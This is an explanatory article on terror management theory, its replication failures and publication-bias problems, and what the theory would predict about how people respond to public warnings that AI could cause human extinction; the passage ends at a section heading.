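# Terror management theory and warnings of human extinction from AI

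## What does terror management theory claim, and what would it predict about extinction warnings?

Terror management theory is the theory in social psychology that cultural beliefs and self-esteem protect people from anxiety about death. It predicts that people who have just thought about dying will defend their beliefs more strongly than usual. The American psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed it in 1986. In most of the research since then, experimenters get some people to think about their own death and others to think about something else, then compare how the two groups judge the people and ideas they meet next.

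People who issue extinction warnings, public messages that AI could kill all or nearly all humans, usually want to build support for precaution, meaning measures such as regulating, slowing or halting AI development. Terror management theory suggests that these warnings could undermine that aim, because they also remind people that they themselves may die. If thoughts of death make people cling to whatever gives them a sense of permanence, some readers might become more attached to their country and keener for it to win a race to build AI. Others might turn to techno-optimism, the belief that advancing technology will solve humanity's main problems, including those it creates, or decide that the danger is not real.

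The best-known warning is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from 2023, in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 more than 2,000 people went further and urged a ban on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, posted that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (The Washington Times, 2026). Under terror management theory, it could matter a good deal that Coxon's warning is about the reader's own death and includes a date, whereas the 2023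 statement is about a category of risk.

### From Becker's books to a testable theory

The underlying idea came from the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker, whose book *The Denial of Death* won a Pulitzer Prize in 1974. Academics at the time mostly dismissed it as untestable speculation. Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski (1998) recall in *Tales from the Crypt* that they came across Becker's books in 1980, while trying to work out what self-esteem is for and why people find it so hard to live peacefully with others unlike themselves. They thought Becker had an answer to both questions, and that they could test it with experiments.

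Becker argued that humans, like other animals, have a strong disposition to stay alive, but are also clever enough to know that they will die, possibly at any moment and from a cause they could not have foreseen. He thought this conflict would make people too frightened to get on with ordinary life if culture did not keep the fear in check. A cultural worldview is a set of beliefs, shared by a group, about how the world came to be, how one ought to live and what happens after death. People who hold one see the world as orderly and lasting, and see themselves as part of what lasts.

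Worldviews offer this permanence in two forms. Literal immortality is the belief that a person or soul survives bodily death, as in heaven or reincarnation. Symbolic immortality is the sense of living on through children, works, a nation or humanity, which an atheist can also feel strongly. A culture offers either form only to people who live up to its standards. Self-esteem, in this theory, is a person's belief that they are doing so. The standards vary widely. Solomon and his co-authors give the examples of growing large pumpkins and winning an Olympic medal.

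The theory's founders trace the link between self-worth and protection from the fear of death to childhood. Small children depend entirely on their parents. As they grow, their parents show affection more readily when they behave well, so they learn to connect being good with being safe. Later they discover that their parents are mortal too, and they transfer their hope of safety to their culture and its rules. *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Pyszczynski, Lockett et al., 2021), a more recent restatement, adds close relationships as another source of protection. Partners, relatives and friends reassure people that their beliefs are sound and their lives are worth something, and their company also provides security in its own right.

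This arrangement is vulnerable because nobody can prove a worldview true. People rely instead on the agreement of those around them, and the mere existence of someone who sincerely believes otherwise weakens that support. Occasionally people convert to the outsider's view. More often, according to Solomon and colleagues, they belittle the outsider, try to win them over or adopt the harmless parts of their way of life. At the extreme, they kill them. In 1998 the theory's founders argued that a species that cannot tolerate rival answers to death, and that has nuclear weapons, might destroy itself. In their argument, terror management could cause extinction, whereas with an extinction warning, the prospect of extinction would trigger terror management.

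Experimenters cannot test the whole theory at once, and they have hardly tested large parts of it, such as the childhood story and the claim about why cultures arose. They test narrower predictions instead. The mortality salience hypothesis has drawn the most attention. Mortality salience is the state of having just thought about one's own death, and the hypothesis is that people in that state will hold harder to their worldview, their self-esteem and their relationships. The anxiety-buffer hypothesis is that people should feel less anxious about a threat if one of those protections has been strengthened. Pyszczynski and colleagues add two predictions about death-thought accessibility, which is how readily death-related words come to mind. It should rise when something undermines a person's worldview and fall again once the person has defended that worldview.

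In an early test of the anxiety-buffer hypothesis, the theory's founders gave students a bogus personality report, flattering for some and neutral for others. Half of each group then watched a video with footage of an autopsy and an electrocution, while the other half watched a harmless one. The gruesome video raised anxiety among students who had received the neutral report, but not among those who had received the flattering one. In a follow-up, students waited for a mild electric shock that never came, while the researchers measured how much their skin sweated, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer. Students who had just heard that they had done very well on a test sweated less.

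### What happens in a standard experiment

In a typical mortality salience study, researchers hide the purpose by telling volunteers that the research is about personality. The volunteers fill out a packet of ordinary questionnaires, plus one with two open questions. The first is about "the emotions that the thought of your own death arouses in you", and the second is about what they expect to happen to them as they physically die and afterwards. They need to write only a few sentences.

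The experimenter randomly assigns other participants to answer the same two questions about a different topic. Dental pain is the classic choice, and Vail, Van Tongeren and colleagues still use it as their example in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2026 handbook of existential psychology. Dental pain is unpleasant but not deadly, so if people who write about death behave differently from people who write about dental pain, unpleasantness alone is a poor explanation.

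Volunteers then fill in a mood questionnaire, read a dull passage or do a word puzzle. These tasks create a short delay, which the theory's account of defences explains. In *The influence of mortality reminders on cultural in‐group versus out‐group takeaway food*, an online study by McCabe and Erdem (2021), the filler tasks took just under three minutes on average.

The experimenter then measures the outcome, usually worldview defence, which means judging people who share one's beliefs or group more favourably and people who threaten them more harshly. The measure that became standard comes from *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues, 1990), in which American students read an interview with a supposed Nobel laureate in political science. In one version the laureate praised the American political system with some reservations. In the other he called the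 country's claim to promote democracy a sham and suggested overthrowing the government. Students rated how likeable and knowledgeable he was. They preferred the admirer to the critic whether or not they had written about death, but those who had written about death preferred him by a wider margin, and that extra margin is the worldview defence.

Some experimenters also measure death-thought accessibility with a word-fragment task. A volunteer sees COFF followed by two blanks and may write COFFEE or COFFIN. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, used 25 fragments, six of which have a death-related solution (BURIED, DEAD, GRAVE, KILLED, SKULL, COFFIN), so each person scores between zero and six. The advantage of the task is that experimenters don't have to ask people whether death is on their mind.

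The first study was simpler than the procedure that later became standard. Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989), in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory*, sent packets of questionnaires to municipal court judges in a large city in the American southwest, and 22 judges returned them. Half the packets included the two questions about death. After a mood checklist, every judge read the same file on a woman charged with prostitution. In it, the prosecutor opposed releasing her without bail because he could not confirm her address or her ties to the community. The judges then set a bond, the sum she would have to pay to go free until her trial. The average bond was $455 among judges who had written about death and $50 among the others.

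The experimenters chose judges because they are trained to decide such cases consistently, so an effect on them would be impressive. They chose prostitution because it offends many people's moral code, and someone who breaks that code challenges the worldview behind it.

The evidence for the famous $405 gap is weaker than it looks. The test statistic was 4.70, and the minimum for conventional significance was 4.35. If the two groups were equal in size, that implies a standard deviation within groups of around $440, which is more than the gap. A bond cannot go below zero and the control judges averaged only $50, so most of that variation must have been among the judges who wrote about death. A few very high bonds may account for much of the gap. The control judges also had one questionnaire fewer, with no questions about dental pain in its place.

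Five further experiments, all with students, addressed some of these worries. One first asked 78 students what they thought of prostitution and compared the third who disapproved most with the third who disapproved least. Among those who disapproved most, the average bond was $414 after the death questions and $78 without them. Among those who disapproved least, it hardly differed ($146 and $118). A general bad mood would not produce that pattern, and the students who had written about death did not rate the experimenter lower either. Another experiment asked for a reward as well as a punishment. Students who had thought about death recommended $3,476 for a woman who had helped the police catch a mugger, while the control group recommended $1,112. A third experiment added a comparison group who wrote about eating and set an average bond of $220, against $474 for those who wrote about death.

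To the experimenters' surprise, the death questions did not make people feel worse. Mood scores were usually the same in both groups, and in one experiment the students who wrote about death reported more positive feelings. When the team recorded pulse and skin resistance, they found no sign of extra arousal. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggested that the defences work fast enough to stop the fear before anyone feels it. That may be right, but it means the experimenters inferred the terror the theory describes without observing it.

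All six samples were small. A 2010 meta-analysis of the published studies supported the effect, but Rife and colleagues list several recent failed attempts to repeat experiments of this type.

### Why the delay matters

Early on, Randolph Ochsmann, a German colleague of the theory's founders, had people think about their own death for twenty minutes, far longer than the two short questions take, and found no worldview defence. This puzzled the founders, because a stronger reminder of death should have had a stronger effect. They then compared the short questions with a more intense exercise, in which people also imagined having advanced cancer, and the short questions produced more defence.

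*A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts* (Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Solomon, 1999) proposes that people defend themselves against thoughts of death in different ways, depending on whether those thoughts are conscious. A proximal defence is a direct response to a conscious thought of death. A person pushes the thought away, tells themselves that they are not the sort of person it happens to, or does something to lower the risk. These responses have a certain logic, because each makes death seem further off. A distal defence is a symbolic response that comes when a person has stopped consciously thinking about death but the thought is still easily brought to mind. Praising one's country, for example, does not prolong anyone's life, but according to the theory, it restores the feeling of belonging to something that will go on.

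According to the theory, someone who reads or writes about death first uses proximal defences to get the thought out of mind. After a few minutes they stop making the effort, and death-related thoughts become more accessible without becoming conscious. They then defend their worldview, which is the distal defence, and accessibility falls. Researchers who measure distal defences too early should therefore find none.

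By Solomon and colleagues' account, several experiments support this sequence. In one, volunteers answered the death questions and then spent three minutes looking for hidden words in a grid of letters. Those who searched for words about television then showed worldview defence, but those who searched for words like "coffin" and "skull", which kept them thinking about death, did not. In another, volunteers had to hold an eleven-digit number in memory, which left them too little attention to suppress the thought of death, and they showed worldview defence at once. Volunteers also showed it at once when experimenters flashed the word "death" on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice, since they then had no conscious thought of death to suppress. However, the large study by Rife and colleagues found that, across 22 laboratories, death-related words came to mind more readily without a delay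 than with one, which is evidence against one step in the sequence.

Experimenters also found worldview defence when they asked people to answer from gut feeling, but not when they asked them to think rationally throughout. Someone who scrolls past a frightening headline is probably closer to the gut-feeling condition, while someone working through a long argument about AI is probably closer to the rational one.

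### What follows for a warning about AI

Applying terror management theory to extinction warnings takes some inference, because the theory is about a person's own death and the experiments mostly use two essay questions. That inference leads to several conflicting predictions.

The simplest prediction is that an extinction warning works like any other reminder of death and makes people defend their worldview more. Suppose a reader takes in that AI could kill everyone, including them, then moves on to something else, and the thought fades without quite going away. If a politician tells them a little later that their country must reach advanced AI before its rivals do, they should like the politician more than they would have before reading the warning. There is some reason to think everyday reminders of death could be enough to produce this effect. The theory's founders stopped people on the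 street in Germany and asked for their views on immigration policy. People stopped in front of a funeral parlour gave higher estimates of how many Germans agreed with them than people stopped 100 metres away.

If this prediction is right, people will defend whatever they already believed. A nationalist should become more nationalistic, and a person who trusts in progress should trust in it more. The believer in progress may also see the person giving the warning as a critic of something they hold dear, like the laureate who attacked the American system. If so, they should judge the warner to be less likeable and less well informed, which is roughly the opposite of what the warner hoped for.

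An extinction warning may not make readers think about their own deaths, which is the first step in the theory's prediction. Solomon and colleagues report that thinking about another person's death did not have the same effect as thinking about one's own. A reader who pictures the end of humanity as a large, abstract event, without picturing their own death, may therefore not be in a state of mortality salience at all. A warning that AI could "kill us all" within a few years is harder to treat as abstract than the word "extinction" in a list with pandemics and nuclear war.

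A rival prediction is that extinction warnings produce less worldview defence than ordinary reminders of death. Symbolic immortality requires something to outlast the person, such as their nation, children or books, but extinction would leave no nation or children, and nobody to read the books. A reader who takes the warning fully seriously therefore gets no comfort from their country's future and has less reason to rally to it. Extinction would not undermine belief in literal immortality, since heaven does not depend on there being people on Earth, and religious readers might rely on that belief more than before.

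The theory's own hypotheses also support the opposite prediction. The founders hold that a threat to people's worldview makes thoughts of death more accessible, and that these thoughts lead people to defend their worldview. The possibility that their nation and everything it has made could vanish is about as complete a threat to a worldview as there could be, so people should defend theirs more fiercely, even though the defence has lost its point. The hypotheses don't establish which prediction is right.

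A shared danger might also change who counts as "us". In July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, McCabe and Erdem asked 488 American adults to rate the safety of various takeaway meals. People who had written about death rated American food slightly safer than people who had written about social exclusion, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the two groups' ratings of Chinese and Italian food did not differ. McCabe and Erdem had expected the people who wrote about death to rate the foreign food as less safe. They suggest that a threat to everyone may have reduced hostility towards foreigners, but acknowledge that their study could not show this. If the same idea applies to AI, extinction warnings would make readers favour their own side more without making them more hostile to its rivals.

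Terror management theory suggests two ways a warning could lead to precaution, the response that the people issuing it want. The first is proximal, meaning that someone who is consciously thinking about a danger may act to reduce it. Pyszczynski and colleagues think this was probably the most common proximal response to COVID-19, when surveys found that 92 per cent of people followed the health guidelines at least to some extent. But the same fear can also lead to denial, and other people dealt with it by deciding that the virus was no worse than flu, or that it only killed the old and the sick.

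Warnings about AI seem less likely than warnings about a virus to lead people to take precautions. In 2020, a frightened person could wash their hands or stay at home and feel safer that evening. An ordinary reader worried about AI can at most support a law or a treaty, whose effect on their own chances of survival is remote and hard to see. If proximal defences serve to make death seem further away, deciding that the experts are exaggerating is an easier way to achieve that than political action. This is a guess from the structure of the theory, and it could be wrong if people find actions such as signing a petition more reassuring than it assumes.

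The other route to precaution is distal and runs through people's values. Studies have found that people try to live up to their culture's values after a reminder of death, but Jonas, Martens and colleagues (2008) point out in *Focus Theory of Normative Conduct and Terror Management Theory* that cultures hold contradictory values, which makes behaviour hard to predict. The theory's founders had already found an example when they asked strongly liberal and strongly conservative Americans to evaluate people of both persuasions. After thinking about death, the conservatives became harsher towards liberals, while the liberals became kinder towards conservatives, presumably because they valued tolerance. So a reader who values prudence, or the interests of future generations, could respond to an extinction warning by supporting stricter rules on AI, and would be defending their worldview just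 as much as the nationalist is.

Taken together, these predictions let a defender of the theory explain almost any result afterwards, including more nationalism or less, and precaution or denial. The predictions can be told apart only if the experimenter establishes in advance when responses will be measured and what each participant already believes. Immediately after the warning, the theory allows denial or precaution but should rule out a surge of patriotism. A few minutes later, people who admire technology and people who distrust it should have moved further apart, according to the polarisation version of the theory, which Pyszczynski and colleagues think is slightly better supported. That version would be hard to maintain if both groups moved in the same direction, whether towards caution or away from it.

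## What happened when the experiments were repeated?

The prediction that extinction warnings will stir up nationalism depends on an older finding, that people who have just thought about death defend their worldview more strongly. The first experiments to show this were small, so it is important to know whether other researchers can repeat the result. Over the past decade or so, several teams have tried, and they mostly found no worldview defence. Many of the teams preregistered their studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data so that they could not pick whichever analysis happened to work.

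### Many Labs 4

The largest attempt to reproduce worldview defence used the design of an experiment published in 1994 by Greenberg, Pyszczynski, Solomon and two colleagues. In the original experiment, American participants wrote about either their own death or watching television. They then read one essay supporting the United States and one criticising it, and said what they thought of each writer. Those who had written about death preferred the pro-American writer by a wider margin.

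In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) repeated this study to test a common explanation for failed replications, that the replicators lacked the expertise to do them properly. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, three of the project's authors, explain that they wanted to measure how much expertise matters. They chose a terror management finding because it had strong support but might still depend on know-how missing from the published article.

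The replication team recruited 21 laboratories across the United States. About half, chosen at random, used an author-advised version, which combined the published procedure with changes and informal tips from several of the original authors. The others knew which study they were repeating, but had to design their own in-house versions from the published method and could not consult an expert.

Neither version reproduced the effect, so the team never found out whether expert advice helps. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, who reanalysed the data in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, quote the published overall effect as g = 0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Here g is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. With an effect this small, a randomly chosen person who had written about death would be more pro-American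 than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the writing made no difference. The interval includes both zero and a small effect in the direction the theory predicts.

Klein, Cook and colleagues counted 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants in their 2019 preprint, but 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants in the published paper. The numbers differ mainly because some in-house laboratories had started before the team preregistered its plan on 15 February 2017. The team later excluded the 566 people tested before that date, about a quarter of the total. It also left laboratories with 60 participants or fewer out of the main analysis. Hoogeveen and colleagues consider it wasteful to discard so much usable data because of a date. The exclusion did not change the conclusion, since the team had not found the effect in the larger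 data set either.

The timing of the study is a more serious worry. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, before and after the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original authors had said that they would not run the study then. An essay praising or attacking America may well have meant something different to students in those months. Klein and colleagues took steps to deal with this, and they accept that the effect might appear only in certain political climates. But that would make the theory much less useful for predicting how people will respond to warnings about AI, because if a bitter election can suppress worldview defence, a heated public argument about technology might too.

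### Which participants should count?

Soon after the preprint appeared, Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski published a reply. Pyszczynski is one of the theory's founders and had worked on the 1994 experiment. The three argued that Klein's team had departed from its preregistered plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each condition at every laboratory. Several laboratories had fewer. When the reply's analysis included only the laboratories that had reached the target, it found a significant effect in line with the original.

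Each side could defend its choice of data, so a group of statisticians and psychologists tried all the choices. Julia Haaf led the first version, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), and Hoogeveen and colleagues later extended it. The researchers listed every rule for leaving out data that either side had used or proposed. Some rules were based on how many people a laboratory had tested or whether it had used the author-advised version. Others were based on who the participants were. The original authors had suggested that the effect might appear only among white people born in the United States, or only among those who also identified strongly with American culture. Combining the rules in every possible way produced 45 data sets.

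For each data set, the team calculated a Bayes factor, which expresses how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another does. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can distinguish evidence that an effect is absent from a shortage of data. It favoured no effect in 43 of the 45 data sets, by up to 17 to 1. In the other two it favoured an effect, but by less than 2 to 1, which is very weak evidence. For all 21 laboratories together, with 2,211 people, the Bayes factor was about 10 to 1 against an effect.

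Those odds depend partly on how large an effect the analysts assumed. Hoogeveen and colleagues assumed that the effect, if it existed, would be around 0.4 standard deviations. When they assumed 0.2 instead, the odds against an effect in the full data set fell to about 5 to 1. The data are therefore strong evidence against a moderate effect and weaker evidence against a small one.

In the data that Chatard and his co-authors preferred, from the seven author-advised laboratories that met the target, Hoogeveen and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.08 among all participants, 0.14 among those who were white and born in the United States, and 0.18 among those who also identified strongly as American. The theory predicts such an increase, because people more attached to America have more to defend. However, the last estimate comes from only 225 people, about a tenth of the original sample, and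 its interval runs from −0.12 to 0.49. When Hoogeveen and colleagues applied the same restrictions to participants in all the laboratories, the estimates did not rise steadily but were 0.01, −0.04 and 0.05.

Chatard and his co-authors had a fair point about sticking to a plan, but discarding the small laboratories made the test weaker. A laboratory with 50 participants cannot show much alone, but its data still add information to the total. Discarding laboratories would make more sense if there were signs of the effect in some places and not in others. Hoogeveen and colleagues looked for such differences and found evidence against them.

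Roy Baumeister, a social psychologist who has argued with the theory's founders for more than three decades, raises a different kind of challenge. He disputes the theory's broader claims but is confident that mortality salience effects are real. *A Review of Multisite Replication Projects in Social Psychology*, which he co-wrote, reports that his own laboratory has found them over a dozen times. He wanted to know why they had not been found in a project with so many participants.

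He and his co-authors reviewed all 36 multi-laboratory replications in social psychology. Four clearly succeeded, five had mixed results and 27 failed. One explanation they favour is that participants were not paying much attention. Many projects had to discard a lot of data, and many had only weak evidence that their procedure had put people in the intended state of mind. The few projects in which people interacted with one another did far better.

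Baumeister's report deserves some weight, since he has no stake in the theory being right. But it is hard to weigh against a preregistered project without knowing how many attempts his laboratory made and how many outcomes it measured each time. Boredom is also a better explanation for failures in online studies, where nobody is watching, than for *Many Labs 4*, in which every laboratory had to film a practice session with an experimenter and a mock participant. Still, students in 2017 may have written their two short answers about death without being much affected by them.

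### Other attempts to find worldview defence

*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) reports two preregistered experiments on patriotism. In the first, run in 2015, 101 psychology students in Norway sat in soundproofed booths and wrote about either death or toothache. After spending five minutes naming the colours of words, they rated essays for and against democratic values, then essays for and against Norway. The essays about Norway were translated from those used in early American experiments and adapted slightly for the country.

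As intended, students preferred the pro-Norwegian essay, rating it 6.5 out of 9 on average, compared with 4.1 for the other. But writing about death did not widen the gap. It was 2.3 points among students who had written about death and 2.4 among those who had written about toothache, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Writing about death did not significantly change students' preference for democratic values either. Sætrevik and Sjåstad had included essays about those values because a rise in patriotism could be a sign of hostility to outsiders, whereas a rise in support for privacy and open debate would be better evidence that people were defending their culture's values.

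With only about 50 people in each group, the Norwegian experiment could have missed a small effect. For the much larger second experiment, in July 2019, the researchers paid 784 Americans 50 cents each to take part online and added a standard delay, a 20-question mood questionnaire. The groups differed in patriotism by 0.01 standard deviations, again in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The margin of error is roughly 0.14 either way, so a small effect could still exist but a moderate one is very unlikely. People who had written about death did not identify more strongly as Americans either.

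The American experiment also bears on the idea that thoughts of death push people further towards what they already believe. Conservative participants were more patriotic than liberal ones, but writing about death did not widen that difference, as it should have if reminders of death polarise people. Outright inattention cannot easily explain the result, because 98 per cent of participants wrote relevant answers to the questions.

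Another result shows how easily a small experiment can mislead. Sætrevik and Sjåstad asked people how they would divide a lottery prize of about a million dollars. In Norway, those who had written about death said they would give 23 per cent to friends and charities, compared with 17 per cent in the other group. The difference was not significant, but it suggested that thoughts of death might make people more generous. In the much larger American sample, those who had written about death were less generous than the other group, and the difference was significant.

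Sætrevik and Sjåstad calculated that their American experiment had over 17 times as many people per condition as a typical published study, which means the typical study had little more than 20 per condition. A researcher would need about 480 people per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.18, the most favourable estimate from *Many Labs 4*. If the true effect is that small, most of the older experiments had little chance of detecting it, and those that reported a significant result must have greatly overestimated it.

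Other teams also had trouble reproducing earlier results. Sætrevik and Sjåstad describe a preregistered 2019 study in which Javier Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues repeated a much-cited experiment and found no evidence of a mortality salience effect. They also mention a 2017 study in which Gillian Pepper and colleagues failed to reproduce earlier results. In a preregistered online experiment in 2018, Joseph Hayes and Jeff Schimel did find that self-esteem dropped after people completed death-related words, but only after excluding some participants in a way they had not planned.

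Simon Schindler and two colleagues thought that the earlier replications had neglected important details of method and theory. In *Defending one's worldviews under mortality salience* (2021), they reported two preregistered laboratory studies that used the classic worldview defence procedure and were designed to address those problems and give the theory a fairer test. Rife and colleagues still list the paper among the failures to replicate key parts of the theory.

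Rife and colleagues also list the experiments by Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), who followed the standard procedure and described their results as a set of failed replications in *Not so terrifying after all?* Rife and colleagues also count as a failure a 2022 study by Peter Chew and Barbara Yap, who tested mortality salience both online and in person. So the failures are not confined to online studies, to Americans or to the months around one election.

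### Does the writing task bring death to mind?

When people write about death and then show no worldview defence, they may have had death on their minds without it affecting how they judged the essays, or the writing task may not have made thoughts of death more accessible. Rife and colleagues tested the task directly by measuring death-thought accessibility instead of patriotism.

Rife's team repeated an experiment by Trafimow and Hughes (2012), who had found that death-related thoughts were more accessible straight after the writing task than after a delay. The new study was a Registered Replication Report, which a journal commits to publishing before the results are known, removing the temptation to publish only positive results. Trafimow and Hughes reviewed the plan beforehand, and Rife's team made every change they recommended.

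Twenty-two laboratories in 11 countries collected data online from 4,641 students, starting in spring 2020. The researchers excluded people who had heard of the theory, didn't follow the instructions, left questions blank or finished in under five minutes. That left about 3,400. Each student wrote about death or dental pain. Half then went straight to a word task, while the others first read a short news article about a renovated hotel and answered four questions about it.

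Some students did the word task from the 2012 experiment, in which they had to make five words out of a jumble of letters. The rest did the more common word-fragment task.

Students who had written about death completed the fragments with 0.17 more death-related words on average than those who had written about dental pain (interval 0.06 to 0.29), or about one extra word for every six students. With the jumbled letters, the difference was only 0.06 words. Both differences were statistically significant across the whole project, but few laboratories could have detected them alone. Only two of the 22 found a significant difference on the fragments. At Michigan State University, which supplied more students than any other site, both groups averaged 1.87 death-related words.

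The study therefore confirms that writing about death makes death-related words come to mind slightly more readily, but it does not show that death is special in this respect. Rife and colleagues point out that people who have just written about almost any subject will probably find related words easier to think of, and that their result may be an ordinary example of this. Testing this would require comparing death with other topics, for instance by checking whether people who write about dental pain become quicker to think of dentists.

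The pandemic complicates the result, because the laboratories collected their data during its first year. Rife and colleagues think it may have made the effect larger than usual, since death was already in the news every day. But it seems at least as likely to have shrunk the gap between the groups, because if everyone was already thinking about death, the students who wrote about dental pain would have been too.

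### The dispute over delay

Researchers usually put a delay between the writing task and the essays because they expect people to suppress thoughts of death at first and those thoughts to rebound later. If so, death-related words should be harder to think of immediately after the writing task than a few minutes later.

Rife and colleagues found the reverse. Among students who had written about death, those who read the hotel article first completed 0.2 fewer death-related words than those who went straight to the fragments. Nine laboratories found a significant drop after the delay and none found a significant rise. With the jumbled letters, the count was also lower after the delay, by 0.11 words.

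These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the effect remained after the delay, when the theory expects worldview defence to appear. If equal numbers of students did the task with and without the delay, and reading about a hotel had no effect on the students who had written about dental pain, the death group's lead would have been about 0.27 words without the delay and 0.07 words after it. The writing task would then have been producing about one extra death-related word for every 14 students by the time a typical experimenter would have handed out the essays.

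This result conflicts with much earlier research. In a 2015 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, Christopher Steinman and John Updegraff concluded that longer delays produced higher death-thought accessibility. Rife and colleagues recorded how long each student spent on the article and found no consistent relationship between that time and the number of death-related words. This counts against one way someone could defend the theory, by arguing that reading one short article does not take long enough for thoughts to rebound.

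The theory's defenders have a better reply. The word tasks do not distinguish conscious thoughts from those that are merely close to consciousness. Students who had just described their own death were probably still thinking about it when they reached the first fragment, which would explain why they completed more fragments with death-related words. This could be consistent with the theory, in which conscious thoughts of death set off proximal defences and do not lead to worldview defence. Defenders would still have to explain why there was no sign of the rebound, which is supposed to be the reason for waiting.

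The commentary *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* is much harsher. It describes suppression and rebound as an assumption that researchers added after the fact to explain why they often found worldview defence after a delay but not immediately. Now that two direct tests have contradicted the assumption, the commentary warns that ignoring the results would move the field towards "degenerative science", meaning research that survives by patching its theory whenever a prediction fails.

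That criticism is a little too strong if it means that nobody had any evidence for the sequence. Trafimow and Hughes acknowledged that it had a lot of indirect support but found that direct tests were lacking, and the direct tests have gone against the theory. After the large replication, Rife and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes without a delay, when death-related thoughts are most accessible. If worldview defence still failed to appear, it would be difficult to blame the timing.

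### From thoughts of death to worldview defence

For terror management theory to hold here, a reminder of death must make death-related thoughts more accessible, and those thoughts must then lead people to defend their worldview. Rife and colleagues found a small increase in accessibility, but the replications that tested for worldview defence did not find it. Anyone who still believes the theory has to explain why death-related thoughts can become slightly more accessible without making people more patriotic.

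One possible explanation is that the writing task evoked thoughts of death too weakly. In *Multilab Replications Provide Theoretical and Methodological Insight*, David Lishner and Christopher Groves compare the task to a hotplate. People who touch a slightly warm plate will reliably report more warmth than people who touch a cold one, but none of them will feel pain. A researcher who never made the plate hotter might wrongly conclude that heat has nothing to do with pain. Similarly, worldview defence may appear only when thoughts of death are much more accessible than the writing task can make them.

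Lishner and Groves's own figures suggest that writing about death was a weak reminder of it. Among students who wrote about death and went straight to unscrambling jumbled letters, only 23 per cent came up with even one death-related word. On the word-fragment task 81 per cent did, but English speakers commonly complete one or two of those fragments with a death-related word whatever they have been writing about. Lishner and Groves add that many of the failed replications never measured death-thought accessibility, so nobody can check whether weak reminders explain the failures.

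This defence also counts against the older studies. In about 80 per cent of the experiments in the 2010 meta-analysis of published work, participants wrote about death, according to Sætrevik and Sjåstad. If the writing task is too weak to produce worldview defence now, it is unclear how it succeeded so often before, with far fewer participants. People may have taken the experiments more seriously when they sat in a room with an experimenter, as Baumeister and his co-authors suspect. Researchers may also have published only the experiments that worked.

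The hotplate argument is also hard to reconcile with the finding by the theory's founders that mild reminders of death worked better than intense ones. Given that finding, they cannot easily say that the reminders in the replications were too mild. They could say that thoughts of death need to be highly accessible while staying outside conscious attention, but then experimenters would need a reliable way to produce that state, and the standard delay does not seem to do so.

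The Norwegian study came closest to measuring both steps in the same people. Its final task tested whether words such as "funeral" slowed people down when they tried to name the colour of the text. Those who had written about death were not significantly slower on such words than the others, and they were no more patriotic. But they had spent around a quarter of an hour on other tasks by then, so the reminder might have worn off. A better design would randomly vary the delay, measure the accessibility of thoughts of death in some participants and worldview defence in others, and use a reminder strong enough to produce a large difference in accessibility.

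An extinction warning could be a stronger or weaker reminder of death than the writing task. The task is more personal than reading a sentence about the fate of humanity, because people describe their own death in their own words. But a psychology student does the task once and knows it is only an exercise, while someone who believes a warning about AI may keep thinking about it for weeks. The replications did not test such lasting worry, but they do mean that experiments that give people one brief reminder and then ask about their country are a poor basis for predicting a nationalist backlash.

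## What does the published record show once selective reporting is allowed for?

The recent replications mostly found no worldview defence, but researchers had already published hundreds of experiments in which reminders of death had an effect. In 2010 Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher combined 277 of them in a meta-analysis. The average effect was a correlation of .35 (confidence interval .32 to .37). That is equivalent to a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations between the groups, more than ten times the estimate from *Many Labs 4*. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had written about death would show the predicted response more strongly about 70 per cent of the time.

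Psychologists took this as strong support partly because the experiments were so varied. As Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019) note in *Are we truly special and unique?*, researchers had measured how much hot sauce people gave to someone who disagreed with them, how much they wanted children, and what they thought of essays about their country. Burke and his co-authors also looked for signs that unsuccessful studies were missing and reported finding none.

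### How leaving out failures inflates an average

Suppose that reminders of death change people's judgements by only 0.2 standard deviations, and that 100 research teams each test this with 28 people per group. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) found that this is about the average group size in the field in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, a review of several hundred experiments. With groups this small, the teams' estimates will vary widely by chance, and a difference must reach about 0.54 standard deviations to be statistically significant. About 11 of the 100 teams will find a significant difference, and their results will average about 0.67. If journals publish only those 11 results, the average published effect will be more than three times the true effect.

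Even if reminders of death had no effect, two or three teams in 100 would find a significant difference in the predicted direction, and their results would average about 0.65. So the published average would be almost the same whether the true effect was small or zero, and fairly close to Burke's 0.75 either way. Large experiments have much less of this problem. With 200 people per group, a difference of 0.2 is enough for significance, so a team doesn't need a lucky overestimate to get published.

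Rodríguez-Ferreiro's team found what looks like an example. The experiment they repeated had 20 people in its two main groups and an effect of 1.13. They found an effect of 0.09 with 128 people.

### Signs that failures are missing

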